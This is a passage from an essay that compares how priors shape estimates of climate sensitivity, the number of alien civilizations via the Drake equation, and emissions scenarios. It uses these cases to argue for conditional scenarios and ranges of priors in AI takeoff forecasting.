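| Frame and others (2005) | Uniform in sensitivity | 1.2 to 11.8°C |
| | Uniform in transient response | 1.2 to 5.2°C |
| Forster and Gregory (2006) | Uniform in sensitivity | 1.2 to 14.2°C |
| | Uniform in the feedback parameter | 1.0 to 4.1°C |
| Forest and others (2006) | Uniform in sensitivity | 2.1 to 8.9°C |
| | Based on expert opinion | 1.9 to 4.7°C |

The lower bounds barely move, while the upper bounds change by a factor of two or three. (The transient response is how much the planet has warmed by the time carbon dioxide doubles, before the oceans have caught up.)

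Forster and Gregory used satellite data to estimate the feedback parameter, which is how much more heat the planet sends into space for each degree of warming. They got 2.3 ± 1.4 watts per square meter per degree. Doubling carbon dioxide traps about 3.7 watts per square meter, so sensitivity is 3.7 divided by the feedback parameter, and the two ends of their estimate give 1.0 and 4.1°C. A prior that is uniform in the feedback parameter has a density proportional to 1/*S*² in terms of sensitivity *S*. It therefore gives 10°C one twenty-fifth of the density of 2°C, while a prior uniform in sensitivity gives them equal density. Takeoff modelers likewise have to choose between a prior uniform in *r* and one uniform in 1/*r*.

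According to the IPCC, Frame and his colleagues proposed settling the matter by using a uniform prior on whichever quantity a study is meant to estimate. A study of climate sensitivity would therefore use a prior that is uniform in sensitivity. They reasoned that readers want to know what a study shows about a quantity, assuming no earlier knowledge of it.

The calculation by Frame, Booth and colleagues also contained errors, which the critic Nic Lewis discovered. Their 2014 *Correction to: "Constraining climate forecasts"* raised the upper bound under the uniform prior from 11.6 to 14.5°C (the IPCC had reported the original bound as 11.8°C). They maintained their central conclusion that prior assumptions explained much of the disagreement over upper bounds.

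Lewis (2014) argued for a Jeffreys prior rather than a uniform one in *Paper justifying AR4's use of a uniform prior for estimating climate sensitivity*. A Jeffreys prior depends on how well the measurements can distinguish a value from nearby ones. At high sensitivities, another degree hardly changes the warming we should have observed so far, so the prior gives these values little weight. By 5°C, its density is less than a hundredth of its peak. Lewis, whose own estimates are relatively low, found that the uniform prior nearly tripled the 95% bound compared with his method.

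This method can't be used for an unanchored takeoff parameter, whatever its merits for climate, because it derives the prior from the precision of an experiment, and no experiment measures the limits of AI software.

### Why 0 to 20 degrees is not neutral

In *Can we believe in high climate sensitivity?* (2006), Annan and Hargreaves objected that the uniform priors expressed strong and implausible beliefs. A uniform prior from 0 to 20°C has an average of 10°C and puts 70% of its probability above 6°C, which hardly any climate scientist had ever believed. Cutting the range to 0 to 10°C still leaves 40% above 6°C. Annan and Hargreaves developed the same argument in a 2011 paper.

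They also showed that Frame's rule can assign two different probabilities to the same statement. Suppose an instrument measures a positive quantity *X* as 2, with a standard error of 0.5. With a uniform prior on *X*, the chance that *X* exceeds 3 is 2.3%. With a uniform prior on *X*⁴, the chance of the same event, *X*⁴ exceeding 81, is 7.8%. Someone who accepted both numbers would pay 0.97 for a bet that returns 1 if *X* is below 3, and 0.07 for a bet that returns 1 if *X*⁴ is above 81. That person would pay 1.04 in total and get back 1 whatever happened.

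The upper limit of a uniform prior on sensitivity also determines much of the answer. If the evidence is a bell curve on the feedback parameter, it never quite rules out a value of zero, which corresponds to infinite sensitivity. The probability of the observed data therefore levels off at high sensitivities instead of falling to zero, and without an upper limit the total probability would be infinite. The next table approximates Annan and Hargreaves's calculation, using a bell curve with a mean of 2.3 and a standard deviation of 0.7 for the satellite evidence.

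| Prior on sensitivity | Chance above 6°C before the data | Chance above 6°C after the data | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 0 to 10°C | 40% | 7% | 7°C |
| Uniform, 0 to 20°C | 70% | 14% | 12°C |
| Uniform, 0 to 50°C | 88% | 23% | 34°C |
| Long-tailed, centered on 2.5°C | 15% | 1% | 4°C |

(The published bound of 14.2°C used an upper limit of 18.5°C, and is somewhat higher than this simplified version would give.)

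Annan and Hargreaves preferred a prior based on what experts had believed before they saw the data. A 1995 survey provided such a prior, and updating it with the satellite evidence gave a range of 1.2 to 3.6°C. The long-tailed prior in the table gave 1.3 to 4.2°C. With that prior, the data could still have shown a high sensitivity. If the satellites had indicated a feedback parameter of about 0.4, the range would have been 6.4 to 14.3°C.

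Expert priors risk counting the same evidence twice, because experts already know how much the planet has warmed. Annan and Hargreaves reduced this risk by pairing the 1995 survey with an analysis that appeared more than ten years later. Takeoff modelers can do something similar if they publish their priors before new measurements arrive. But they have nothing like the satellite evidence to correct a prior on the distance to limits.

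Annan and Hargreaves conceded that no prior represents true ignorance. The climatologist Judith Curry went further in *Probabilistic(?) estimates of climate sensitivity* (2011), arguing that scientists knew too little to justify any single distribution. She suggested methods that assign a range of probabilities. Her objection would have been stronger if researchers had had only the satellite record.

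### Several kinds of evidence

*An assessment of Earth's climate sensitivity using multiple lines of evidence* (Sherwood, Webb and colleagues, 2020) was written by 25 scientists, including Annan and Hargreaves. They combined three kinds of evidence: studies of individual feedbacks such as clouds, the warming since the 19th century, and reconstructions of ancient climates. They used a closely related measure of sensitivity, based on the first 150 years after a sudden increase in carbon dioxide. Their baseline prior was uniform in the feedback parameter, and they also tested a prior uniform in sensitivity.

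| Calculation | 66% range | 5–95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2.6–3.9°C | 2.3–4.7°C |
| Uniform prior on sensitivity | 2.8–4.5°C | 2.4–5.7°C |
| Longer tails on many of the inputs | 2.5–4.0°C | 2.2–4.9°C |
| Leaving out recent warming, cold periods or warm periods (widest limits) | 2.3–4.1°C | 2.0–5.1°C |

Changing the prior now moves the upper bound by 1°C, whereas the equivalent change moved it by 10°C in the Forster and Gregory study. The prior lost most of its influence because probabilities from independent evidence multiply. If each of three independent sets of data is ten times as probable at a sensitivity of 3°C as at 8°C, the three together are a thousand times as probable at 3°C.

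For sensitivity to exceed 4.5°C, several unlikely things would have to be true at once. Clouds would have to amplify warming more than satellites and detailed models suggest. Either air pollution would need to have masked a lot of past warming, or the recent pattern of ocean temperatures would need to be masking stronger feedbacks. The ice sheets and dust of the last ice age would also need to have cooled the planet much less than expected, unless feedbacks were much weaker in cold climates. Sherwood and colleagues found that the ice age provides the strongest evidence against high sensitivity.

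Without the studies of individual feedbacks, the upper tail would again have depended heavily on the prior. Even with all the evidence, most of the narrowing came from raising the lower end of the range. The IPCC followed in 2021 by raising the bottom of its likely range from 1.5 to 2.5°C.

Later researchers have replaced single parts of the calculation. *Last Glacial Maximum pattern effects reduce climate sensitivity estimates* revised the estimate of how feedbacks in the ice age differed from those in today's climate, and also tested an ice age 6°C colder than the present instead of 5°C. *Observational constraints from global ice-phase fraction indicate moderate climate sensitivity* updated one cloud feedback and left the rest of the evidence unchanged. Readers can trace such revisions to a particular measurement, which is rarely possible when a takeoff forecaster changes a guess.

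### When the tail dominates the expected loss

A small probability of extreme warming could account for most of the expected damage. In Roe and Baker's distribution, the density at high temperatures falls as 1/*T*². If damage grows as *T*², each extra degree adds about the same amount to the expected damage, however high the temperature, so the total depends on where the modeler cuts off the tail.

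The economist Martin Weitzman developed a more general version of this argument in 2009, which he called the dismal theorem. Let *y* be the logarithm of future consumption. In a standard economic model, the value of one more unit of consumption is $e^{-\eta y}$, where η measures aversion to risk, so it rises steeply as people become poorer. If *y* follows a bell curve with a known spread, the expected value is finite. But if economists have to estimate the spread from limited data, *y* follows a distribution whose tails thin only as a power of *y*. The exponential grows faster than the tail thins, so

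$$E\!\left[e^{-\eta y}\right]=\infty$$

for any finite number of observations. Taken literally, this means that society should give up almost anything today to have slightly more in the worst futures. Weitzman didn't take the infinity literally. He thought a model needed some limit on how bad the worst outcome could be, but the answer would then depend heavily on that limit, which is very hard to estimate.

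William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied that the theorem holds only if the tail is fat enough and the value of extra consumption rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. Otherwise, the expected loss can be finite and ordinary cost-benefit analysis still works. He also pointed out that the same reasoning would justify almost unlimited spending to reduce any tiny risk of extinction, such as an asteroid strike. Governments could also cut emissions if they learned that sensitivity was high.

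Nordhaus's first point also applies to takeoff. If the loss from the worst outcome is large but finite, the tail can add no more to the expected loss than its probability times that loss. That probability still matters a great deal, and it depends on the prior. Davidson and Houlden's hard bound on the distance to limits sets the chance of the most extreme takeoffs to zero, which removes Weitzman's problem by assumption.

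His point about learning is less reassuring for takeoff. Warming unfolds over decades, so governments have time to change course. In a takeoff lasting a few months, they might have to act before anyone knew how fast it would be.

### What takeoff models lack

Takeoff modelers can test their priors the way Sherwood and colleagues did. They could publish each forecast under three priors, log-uniform on *r*, uniform on *r* and uniform on 1/*r*, so that readers can see how much depends on the choice. They can also look for unstated priors. Annan and Hargreaves (2020), in *Bayesian deconstruction of climate sensitivity estimates using simple models*, showed that many published climate estimates contain an implicit prior, including some that seemed to come from data alone. In the AI 2027 takeoff forecast, the prior on waiting times is likewise an implicit prior on *r*.

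The largest difference from AI takeoff is that climate scientists had data to combine. Carbon dioxide and temperature have changed many times, and the same physical feedbacks operated each time. Nobody has observed fully automated AI research on any scale. Climate scientists also largely agree on how feedbacks determine warming, whereas takeoff modelers still dispute the basic equation.

Takeoff modelers have several estimates of *r*, from computer vision, chess, reinforcement learning and language models, but they all describe research by people. Applying any of them to automated research requires the same extrapolation, so they aren't independent in the way that cloud measurements and ice-age temperatures are. Suppose three estimates each have a 20% chance of being much too high. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three are much too high is less than 1%. If the errors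 all come from the shared extrapolation, the chance is 20%, and adding a fourth estimate of the same kind wouldn't lower it.

Studies of individual feedbacks may be the most useful model to follow. Researchers can't observe a full takeoff in advance, but they can test parts of the loop, such as how much AI labor achieves with a fixed number of chips. These experiments could narrow the priors on *r* and *p* near the start of takeoff, but would provide much less evidence about the distance to limits.

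## The Drake equation and the case for wide priors

Astronomers who estimate how many civilizations share our galaxy are in much the same position as takeoff modelers. Climate scientists could correct a poor prior with measurements, but these astronomers have almost none. They know of only one planet with life, their own, and they would be living on such a planet however rare life was.

Their usual starting point is an equation that the astronomer Frank Drake wrote in 1961 for the number of civilizations in the Milky Way that we could detect:

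$$N=R_*\,f_p\,n_e\,f_l\,f_i\,f_c\,L$$

Stars form at a rate of $R_*$ a year. A fraction $f_p$ of them have planets, and each star with planets has $n_e$ habitable ones. Life starts on a fraction $f_l$ of those habitable planets, and intelligence evolves on a fraction $f_i$ of the planets with life. A fraction $f_c$ of intelligent species become detectable, and they stay detectable for $L$ years on average.

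Many people who put their best guesses into the Drake equation estimate that the galaxy has many civilizations, yet nobody has found any sign of another one. This conflict is called the Fermi paradox. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) argue in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* that it comes from using single guesses for quantities that nobody knows. Their paper is probably the strongest case for carrying full uncertainty through a model.

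### Nine uncertain factors

Their toy example has nine factors, which multiply to give the chance that a civilization arises at a given star. Each factor could be anywhere between 0 and 0.2. With a best guess of 0.1 for each, the chance is one in a billion, so a galaxy of 100 billion stars should have about 100 civilizations. The chance of an empty galaxy is then

$$(1-10^{-9})^{10^{11}}\approx e^{-100}\approx 4\times10^{-44}$$

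When Sandberg and colleagues drew each factor from a uniform prior between 0 and 0.2, the galaxy was empty in 21% of draws.

The average expected number of civilizations is still 100, because the average of a product of independent factors equals the product of their averages. But a few runs with very high values account for most of it. Each factor can be at most twice its best guess but has a 5% chance of being less than a tenth of it. Only 18% of runs have an expected number above 100. The median is about 9, and a quarter of runs are below 1.

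If a run has an expected number *N*, its chance of being empty is about $e^{-N}$. Once *N* is large this chance is practically zero, so the crowded runs can't offset the sparse ones. In general,

$$E\!\left[e^{-N}\right]\ge e^{-E[N]}$$

Multiplying best guesses gives the right-hand side, but the left-hand side is the actual chance of an empty galaxy.

The gap depends on how wide the priors are. If each factor lay between 0.05 and 0.15, the best guess for each would still be 0.1, but the chance of an empty galaxy would be well under 0.1%. Correlation between the factors matters less. If all nine had the same unknown value between 0 and 0.2, the chance of an empty galaxy would be 28%.

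### Priors for the real equation

For the Drake equation itself, Sandberg and colleagues used these priors:

| Quantity | Prior |
|---|---|
| Stars formed per year | Log-uniform, 1 to 100 |
| Fraction of stars with planets | Log-uniform, 0.1 to 1 |
| Habitable planets per system | Log-uniform, 0.1 to 1 |
| Times life would start on a habitable planet | Lognormal, median 1, standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude |
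| Fraction of living planets with intelligence | Log-uniform, 0.001 to 1 |
| Fraction of intelligent species that become detectable | Log-uniform, 0.01 to 1 |
| Years a civilization stays detectable | Log-uniform, 100 to 10 billion |

The fourth prior is by far the widest. Sandberg and colleagues break the origin of life into the time available, the volume of suitable chemicals and the rate at which life starts in a given volume. They think the time is uncertain by about 3 orders of magnitude and the volume by at least 20, since life might need a thin film in special conditions rather than a whole ocean. They base the rate on an analogy with proteins. Finding a protein's folded shape by random search could take more than 10^200 times the age of the universe, and forming the first living system might have required a similar search. They settle on a total uncertainty of 200 orders of magnitude.

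If life starts an average of λ times per habitable planet, the fraction of such planets with life is $1-e^{-\lambda}$. Under this prior, there is only about a 2% chance that the fraction lies between 1% and 99%, so life is very likely to be on almost all habitable planets or almost none.

*Do SETI Optimists Have a Fine-Tuning Problem?* (2024) gives an intuitive reason for a prior of this shape. If a chemist drops an unknown compound into many identical beakers, it will probably dissolve in nearly all of them or nearly none, rather than in about half.

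The next table gives the results. Sandberg and colleagues take *N* below 1 to mean that we are alone in the galaxy, and *N* below 10^-10 to mean that we are alone in the observable universe.

| Calculation | Median *N* | Alone in the galaxy | Alone in the observable universe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random combinations of published guesses | 100 | 30% | 10% |
| Their own priors | 0.32 | 52% | 38% |
| Own priors, after finding nobody at 1,000 stars | 0.19 | 53% | 39% |
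| Own priors, after seeing no sign of settlement of our part of the galaxy | 8 × 10^-35 | 99.6% | 85% |

With their own priors, the mean of *N* is 27 million, although the median is less than one.

The absence of alien settlers lowers the median estimate of the fraction of planets with life by a factor of about 10^37, but hardly changes the estimate of how long civilizations last. Sandberg and colleagues conclude that the empty sky is weak evidence about whether humanity will survive. That conclusion depends on which prior is widest, because surprising evidence most changes the estimate of the least certain parameter.

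### How much depends on the origin of life

Sandberg and colleagues tested how much of the result came from the origin of life alone. When they set every other quantity to its most optimistic published value, the chance that we are alone was still 41% for the galaxy and 32% for the observable universe.

Critics object that the result for the observable universe also requires this one very wide prior. One detailed critique proposed a log-uniform prior from 0.01 to 1 for the fraction of planets with life. If the other priors stay the same, the chance that we are alone falls to about 20% for the galaxy and to exactly zero for the observable universe, because *N* can't go below 10^-7. With the critic's other changes, the figure for the galaxy was 6%.

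The critic based that range on a 2002 study by Lineweaver and Davis, which used life's early start on Earth to conclude, with 95% confidence, that life begins on more than 13% of Earth-like planets. Brewer, in *The Implications of the Early Formation of Life on Earth* (2008), showed that this conclusion depended on a uniform prior, which puts 87% of its probability above 13% before anyone looks at the data.

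The early start is still evidence, but its strength is limited. Intelligence took almost four billion years to evolve, so people could only find themselves on a planet where life began fairly early. Spiegel and Turner (2011), in *Bayesian analysis of the astrobiological implications of life's early emergence on Earth*, show that the evidence favors a very high rate over a very low one by roughly

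$$\frac{\text{time life could have taken and still led to us}}{\text{time life actually took}}$$

The ratios range from 1.1 to 15 for plausible dates. Each ratio is the same whether the low rate is one in a million or one in 10^100, so the evidence can't show how low a low rate might be.

Kipping (2020), in *An Objective Bayesian Analysis of Life's Early Start and Our Late Arrival*, calculated odds of at least 2.8 to 1 in favor of a rapid start. After researchers dated the common ancestor of all known life to 4.2 billion years ago, Kipping (2025), in *Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs*, raised them to 13 to 1. The Sandberg prior gives rapid and slow starts about equal probability. Updating it on odds of 13 to 1 would reduce the chance that we are alone in the observable universe to

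$$\frac{0.38}{0.5\times13+0.5}\approx5\%$$

Odds of 3 to 1 would reduce it only to 19%. Kipping adds that planets like the early Earth may be rare, so life could be rare even if it starts quickly in the right conditions. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (Brewer, Lewis and Goodman, 2026) also concludes that life's early start doesn't rule out life being very rare.

The choice between ordinary-looking priors matters much more than the evidence that life exists on Earth. In *Beyond Mediocrity*, Balbi and Lingam (2023) used only that evidence and an assumed ten million habitable planets in the galaxy to calculate how rare life could be. The 95% lower bound on the chance of life per planet was about 5% under a uniform prior and one in ten million under a log-uniform prior. Under a prior uniform in the reciprocal of that chance, it was 2.5 × 10^-15, close to the lowest value they allowed.

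### The width of the widest prior

Sandberg and colleagues chose a generous median for the rate at which life starts, and they note that raising it by another ten orders of magnitude makes little difference. The spread matters more. This table keeps their other priors and changes only the standard deviation of that rate:

| Standard deviation, in orders of magnitude | Alone in the galaxy | Alone in the observable universe |
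|---|---|---|
| 50 (published) | 52% | 38% |
| 20 | 48% | 25% |
| 10 | 41% | 10% |
| 5 | 31% | 1% |

A standard deviation of five orders of magnitude already reflects great ignorance, but it gives a very different answer for the observable universe.

The case for 50 is weak. Critics point out that early life probably relied on unknown chemical reactions that sped up the search, so the time a protein would need to fold by random search may not be relevant. Sandberg and colleagues acknowledge that real proteins fold quickly because they evolved to, and that the first life would have needed some other, speculative mechanism. The need for such a mechanism is a reason to take very low rates seriously, but it doesn't establish how much probability to give them.

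Another objection is that a fraction can't exceed 1 but can be arbitrarily small, so adding uncertainty tends to make an empty galaxy look more likely, even when the uncertainty is about additional ways for life to begin. Defenders of the paper reply that this is why there is no paradox, and that anyone who wants to restore it has to show that none of the factors could be tiny. The reply is a good one, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. Discovering a new way for life to begin should raise the estimated rate, and a modeler who only widens the prior ignores that.

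### Hidden uncertainty and well-founded tails

Sandberg and colleagues show that best guesses hide real uncertainty, which is a different claim from saying that a model gives a trustworthy probability for an extreme outcome. Best guesses that predict 100 civilizations imply a chance of about 10^-44 that the galaxy is empty, while the alternatives above give chances between 6% and 52%, all high enough to make an empty galaxy unsurprising.

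The paper's 38% for the observable universe is much less secure, because reasonable people could choose priors that give 25%, 1% or zero. The paper's argument doesn't depend on that exact number, and the paper describes the result as a statement about what we know rather than a measurement. But it would be a mistake to treat 38% as an established probability.

Norton's *Cosmic Confusions* describes how such mistakes arise. Evidence that is neutral about each of many possibilities can appear to support the statement that one of them is true, because their probabilities add up. Nobody has evidence for a rate of 10^-50 per planet, or for 10^-51, but a wide enough prior gives such rates a large combined probability. *The Bayesian Who Knew Too Much* (Benétreau-Dupin, 2014) proposes representing ignorance with a family of probability distributions instead of one. If the family includes all four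 spreads in the table, the chance that we are alone in the observable universe ranges from 1% to 38%.

The problem is more obvious with even wider priors. The physicist Max Tegmark gave the distance between neighboring civilizations a log-uniform prior, and argued that our nearest neighbor is probably beyond the observable universe. The observable universe (10^27 meters) is only six orders of magnitude larger than the galaxy (10^21 meters). If the prior runs from 10^21 to 10^40 meters, distances between those two sizes get 32% of the probability. If it runs to 10^100, they get 8%. Lacki's *The Log Log Prior for the Frequency of Extraterrestrial Intelligences* (2016) proposed a prior that is uniform in the logarithm of the logarithm, which gives less weight to the most extreme values. With the same limits of 10^21 and 10^100 meters, it would raise the 8% to 16%.

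A more recent simulation has the same strength and weakness. Spahn and Teufl (2026), in *Revisiting the Fermi Paradox*, modeled how long planets take to develop life, intelligence and detectable technology, and drew most of these times from log-uniform priors. The median chance that we would have received a signal by now was below 42%, even with many habitable planets, so silence is not very surprising. But they call their ranges "certainly arbitrary" and assume that signals can reach us from up to 500 light-years away. In their worked example, the chance of contact is 23% with that limit and only 0.2% with a limit of 100 light-years.

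### What this means for takeoff

Using only best guesses leaves out just as much uncertainty in a takeoff model. At the median values in the Davidson and Houlden simulation, AI starts out making four years of progress a year and peaks at about five. A forecast from those medians alone would make three years of progress in one year certain and ten years impossible, whereas the simulation gives them probabilities of 57% and 18%. This difference is a strong reason to run the simulation, but it doesn't make the 18% well founded, because that figure depends heavily on the assumed decline in *r*.

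In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Bates applied the Sandberg method to the risk of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI. Bates argued that "means are misleading" when uncertainty spans orders of magnitude, and gave a best estimate of 1.6%, using the geometric mean of the odds across simulated cases. The ordinary average of the same results was 9.65%. Critics replied that the ordinary average is right for a bet. If the risk is equally likely to be 1% or 49%, the chance of catastrophe is 25%, while the geometric mean of the odds gives 9%. The toy galaxy's 21% is also an ordinary average, taken over the chance of emptiness in each run. Using mean inputs can mislead, but once each run has a probability for the outcome, the modeler should average those probabilities.

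*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* questions whether any of the risk estimates cited in policy debates is justified, though it doesn't object to forecasting as research. Bates's method can't settle whether such estimates are justified, because it only combines the ones people put into it.

Widening the priors in the Drake equation mostly adds probability to an empty galaxy, because the fraction of planets with life can't exceed 1. The returns to software research have no such cap, so a wider prior on *r* adds probability both to an explosion and to a fizzle, in which progress soon slows down. A forecaster who argues that our ignorance makes an explosion more likely therefore needs a reason to think the uncertainty is lopsided.

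There is some reason to think the distribution is lopsided toward a fizzle. An explosion requires *r* to be above 1, AI labor to make up for scarce chips, the limits of software to be distant and training cycles to be short. If each condition has a 70% chance and they are independent, the chance of all four is 24%. One failure can stop an explosion, just as one tiny factor in the Drake equation can imply an empty galaxy. But the objection about extra routes to life applies here too, so a modeler who lists possible obstacles to an explosion should also ask whether AI researchers could find a way around each one.

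## Reporting conditional scenarios in place of one probability

A modeler who can't defend any prior on a parameter can still run the model at chosen values and report each result as a conditional scenario. Each result holds for the assumed values, and the modeler assigns those values no probability. Climate scientists have treated future greenhouse gas emissions this way for more than 25 years.

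### Forty futures without probabilities

For its *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios* (2000), the IPCC used six computer models and a wide range of assumptions about population, economic growth, technology and politics to produce 40 scenarios for emissions in the 21st century. It gave none of them a probability and warned readers not to treat any of them as a best guess or a median. It advised researchers to use several scenarios in any analysis, and told them not to combine the population from one scenario with the economic growth from another, because the assumptions within each scenario were meant to be consistent.

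The climate scientist Stephen Schneider objected in *Nature* in 2001 that readers would supply their own probabilities. As the IPCC later summarized this argument, decision-makers will inevitably assign probabilities, and experts would do it better because they have techniques for controlling known biases. Grubler and Nakicenovic replied in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate* (2001) that researchers should study all the potential outcomes rather than try to guess the most likely one. They thought it was unsound to assign probabilities to human choices.

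One reason to agree with them is that people react to forecasts. If governments believe a forecast of high emissions and cut emissions in response, the forecast turns out wrong. Dessai and Hulme (2004), in *Does climate adaptation policy need probabilities?*, called this kind of behavior largely intractable for prediction. They concluded that it was still unresolved whether probabilities were useful for adapting to climate change.

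Schneider's warning proved right two weeks after the reply in *Nature*, when Wigley (2001) and a coauthor published probabilities for future warming in *Science*. The IPCC hadn't provided the emissions distribution they needed, so they treated 35 scenarios as equally likely. This applies the principle of indifference to a list, so the answer depends on who compiled the list. If the IPCC's modelers had written ten more high-growth scenarios, high growth would have become more probable without any new evidence.

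In 2007, the IPCC still defined scenarios as plausible descriptions "without ascribed likelihoods." Other researchers tried to supply the likelihoods. Ho, Budescu and Bosetti (2019), in *Not all carbon dioxide emission scenarios are equally likely*, asked experts to judge how likely the scenarios were.

### How a worst case became business as usual

The best-known misreading concerns RCP8.5, a scenario from 2011 in which carbon dioxide emissions triple by 2100 and coal use grows fivefold. Its designers meant it as a worst case and chose it from near the 90th percentile of the published baseline scenarios, which assume no further effort to limit climate change. But many people came to describe it as "business as usual," the most likely future without new policies. Hausfather, Peters and Forster (2026), in *On the death of RCP8.5*, partly blame poor communication between the energy modelers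 who made the scenarios and the climate scientists who used them.

In 2020 Hausfather and Peters called on researchers to stop presenting the worst case, RCP8.5, as the most likely outcome. *RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO2 emissions* (2020) defended the scenario because its total emissions were within 1% of the actual total so far, and because it was the best match up to mid-century under current and stated policies. The match with past emissions is weak evidence about 2100, since a total built up over many decades changes little during a scenario's first few years.

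In April 2026, Van Vuuren and colleagues (2026) published the framework for a new set of scenarios with lower maximum emissions. They called the old high-emission levels "implausible," citing cheaper renewable energy, climate policy and recent emissions. President Donald Trump announced that the UN's top climate committee had admitted its projections were wrong. McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather (2026), in *Factcheck*, called that claim false. A worst-case scenario describes what could happen, so it is not a failed forecast if it doesn't happen.

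Calling a scenario implausible is still a judgment about probability. Modelers who publish a handful of scenarios to span the plausible outcomes, as in Carbon Brief's *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, have to decide which outcomes count as plausible, just as a modeler with a uniform prior has to choose its bounds.

The misreading also distorted how people measured progress. The new medium scenario, which roughly follows current policies, leads to about 2.8°C of warming by 2100. That is 1.7°C less than under RCP8.5 but only about 0.7°C less than under the average baseline scenario, which Hausfather and colleagues consider a much fairer point of comparison.

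Climate scientists give probabilities within each emissions scenario. For the medium scenario, 841 runs of a simple climate model give a 90% range of 2.1 to 3.7°C of warming and about a 2% chance of at least 4°C. For the new high scenario, the range is 2.5 to 4.4°C. IAMC's *Scenarios for CMIP7*, from a consortium of modeling groups, also notes that warming could still exceed 4°C. Climate scientists assume the emissions and put a distribution on the climate's response, for which they have data. A takeoff modeler could likewise report separate results for several assumed distances to the limits of AI software and put priors only on inputs with some evidence behind them.

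### A conditional table for takeoff

The Davidson and Houlden model can produce such scenarios without a simulation. The next table assumes an eightfold initial speed-up, a parallel-labor exponent of 0.3, constant returns to research and no ceiling on software. Counting from full automation, three years of progress is then 24 software doublings and ten years is 80.

| *r* | Time for three years of progress | Time for ten years of progress |
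|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 68 months | About 14,000 years |
| 1 | 9 months | 30 months |
| 1.2 | 6 months | 10 months |
| 2.4 | 3 months | 3.3 months |

The published forecast gives a 57% chance of three years of progress within one year. A reader can't tell from that number how the answer depends on *r*. Under the table's assumptions, three years of progress fit into the first year if *r* is above about 0.9, and ten years fit if it is above about 1.16. Someone who thinks the computer vision estimate was adjusted too far, or not far enough, can find the row that matches their view.

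The table doesn't show how likely each row is, so readers may treat the rows as equally likely. Three of the four rows reach three years of progress within a year, which might suggest a 75% chance. Adding rows for 0.4 and 0.5 would lower that to 50%. Both numbers reflect only the choice of rows, like the equal weights on the 35 emissions scenarios.

The table also leaves out the ceiling on software progress. If software is 11 orders of magnitude from its limits and *r* falls in a straight line, as in the published model, three years of progress at a starting *r* of 1.2 takes about 7 months, compared with 6 without a ceiling. Ten years of progress takes more than a million years instead of 10 months, because *r* is close to zero by then. At a starting *r* of 2.4, ten years of progress still takes only about 5.6 months. A table without a ceiling is therefore fairly accurate for the first few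 years of progress but can be badly wrong for the next few.

The IPCC's warning about mixing parts of different scenarios applies here too. Because the weight on labor affects the initial speed-up, *p* and *r* together, changing it gives much more varied results than changing *r* alone:

| Weight on labor | Initial speed-up | *p* | *r* | Time for three years of progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 6 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 18 months |
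| 1/2 | 15 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 3.3 months |
| 2/3 | 38 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 3 weeks |

With the speed-up fixed at 8 and *p* at 0.3, raising *r* from 0.8 to 1.6 shortens the time from 17 months to 4. The slowest case takes about four times as long as the fastest, compared with 24 times in the table.

### Conditional results in takeoff forecasts

Takeoff researchers already publish some results this way. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* plots AI progress for initial speed-ups of 2, 8 and 32, for an *r* of 0.6, 1.2 and 2.4, and for ceilings 7, 10.5 and 14 years of progress away. Each plot varies one input, so readers can see the effect of that input but not the effect of changing several together.

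The paper also has an online tool that accepts other inputs, including the share of past AI progress that came from software. If that share was three quarters instead of half, three years of progress takes 16 software doublings instead of 24, and the table's figure for an *r* of 1 falls from 9 months to 6. Epoch AI built a similar tool for the Full Takeoff Model that compares several scenarios side by side. Epoch AI still considers the Monte Carlo analysis especially important, because it thinks the analysis is a good summary of the most plausible developments under the model.

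Even the 57% is conditional. Davidson and Houlden assume that nobody pauses to understand what the AI is doing, to make it safe or to assess legal risks. They also assume that each doubling of effective compute keeps improving AI as much as it has in recent years. They give no probability that these conditions will hold.

Davidson and Houlden estimate an 18% chance of ten years of progress in one year in their main version, and a 32% chance in a variant where AI speeds up research gradually before full automation. The variant starts earlier, with a median *r* of 1.7 and a more distant ceiling. They report both results without averaging them.

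In August 2026, the AI Futures Project went further and decided to forecast only what would happen if AI companies moved as fast as technically feasible. Its documentation had implied that its forecasts allowed for deliberate slowdowns, such as government restrictions, but some of its forecasters had assumed there would be none. The project thought a forecast without slowdowns would be more informative than estimating the likelihood of slowdowns of various sizes.

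The forecasters kept their priors on technical parameters such as research taste, so they treat human choices as assumptions and the rest as distributions, much as climate scientists do. This division makes sense for the reason Dessai and Hulme gave. AI companies and governments read takeoff forecasts, and a forecast of a very fast takeoff could persuade them to slow down. But anyone who needs a date has to add an estimate of how much they will slow down.

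### A range of answers from a set of priors

A modeler who finds one prior too precise and no prior too vague can use several. Robust Bayesian analysis runs the same calculation with every prior in a set and reports the lowest and highest answers. With an eightfold speed-up, *p* at 0.3 and no ceiling, the chance of three years of progress in the first year is the chance that *r* exceeds 0.9. Three priors with bounds of 0.4 and 3.6 give these results:

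| Prior | Chance of three years of progress in the first year |
|---|---|
| Uniform in 1/*r* | 38% |
| Log-uniform | 63% |
| Uniform in *r* | 84% |

The modeler would report a range of 38% to 84%. Informative data would narrow that range, as they did for climate sensitivity.

Imprecise probability uses the same arithmetic but interprets it differently. A robust Bayesian may believe that one prior in the set is right without knowing which, whereas in imprecise probability the whole set represents what the person believes. The lowest probability from the set is the most that person would pay for a bet that returns 1 if the event happens, and the highest is the least they would accept to sell it. Someone with a range of 38% to 84% would neither buy nor sell the bet at 0.60.

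A more systematic way to build the set is to keep the published prior but allow some chance, ε, that it is badly wrong. That share of the probability can then follow any distribution at all. If the published prior gives an event the probability $P_0$, the range is

$$(1-\varepsilon)P_0\;\le\;P\;\le\;(1-\varepsilon)P_0+\varepsilon$$

Setting ε at 20% has these effects on the Davidson and Houlden forecast:

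| Progress in one year | Published probability | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Three years | 57% | 46% to 66% |
| Ten years | 18% | 14% to 34% |
| Thirty years | 0 | 0 to 20% |

The probability of the most extreme outcome changes most in relative terms, because its published value depends entirely on the hard bound. But the upper limit of 20% is just ε, which the modeler chose, so it is not evidence about AI.

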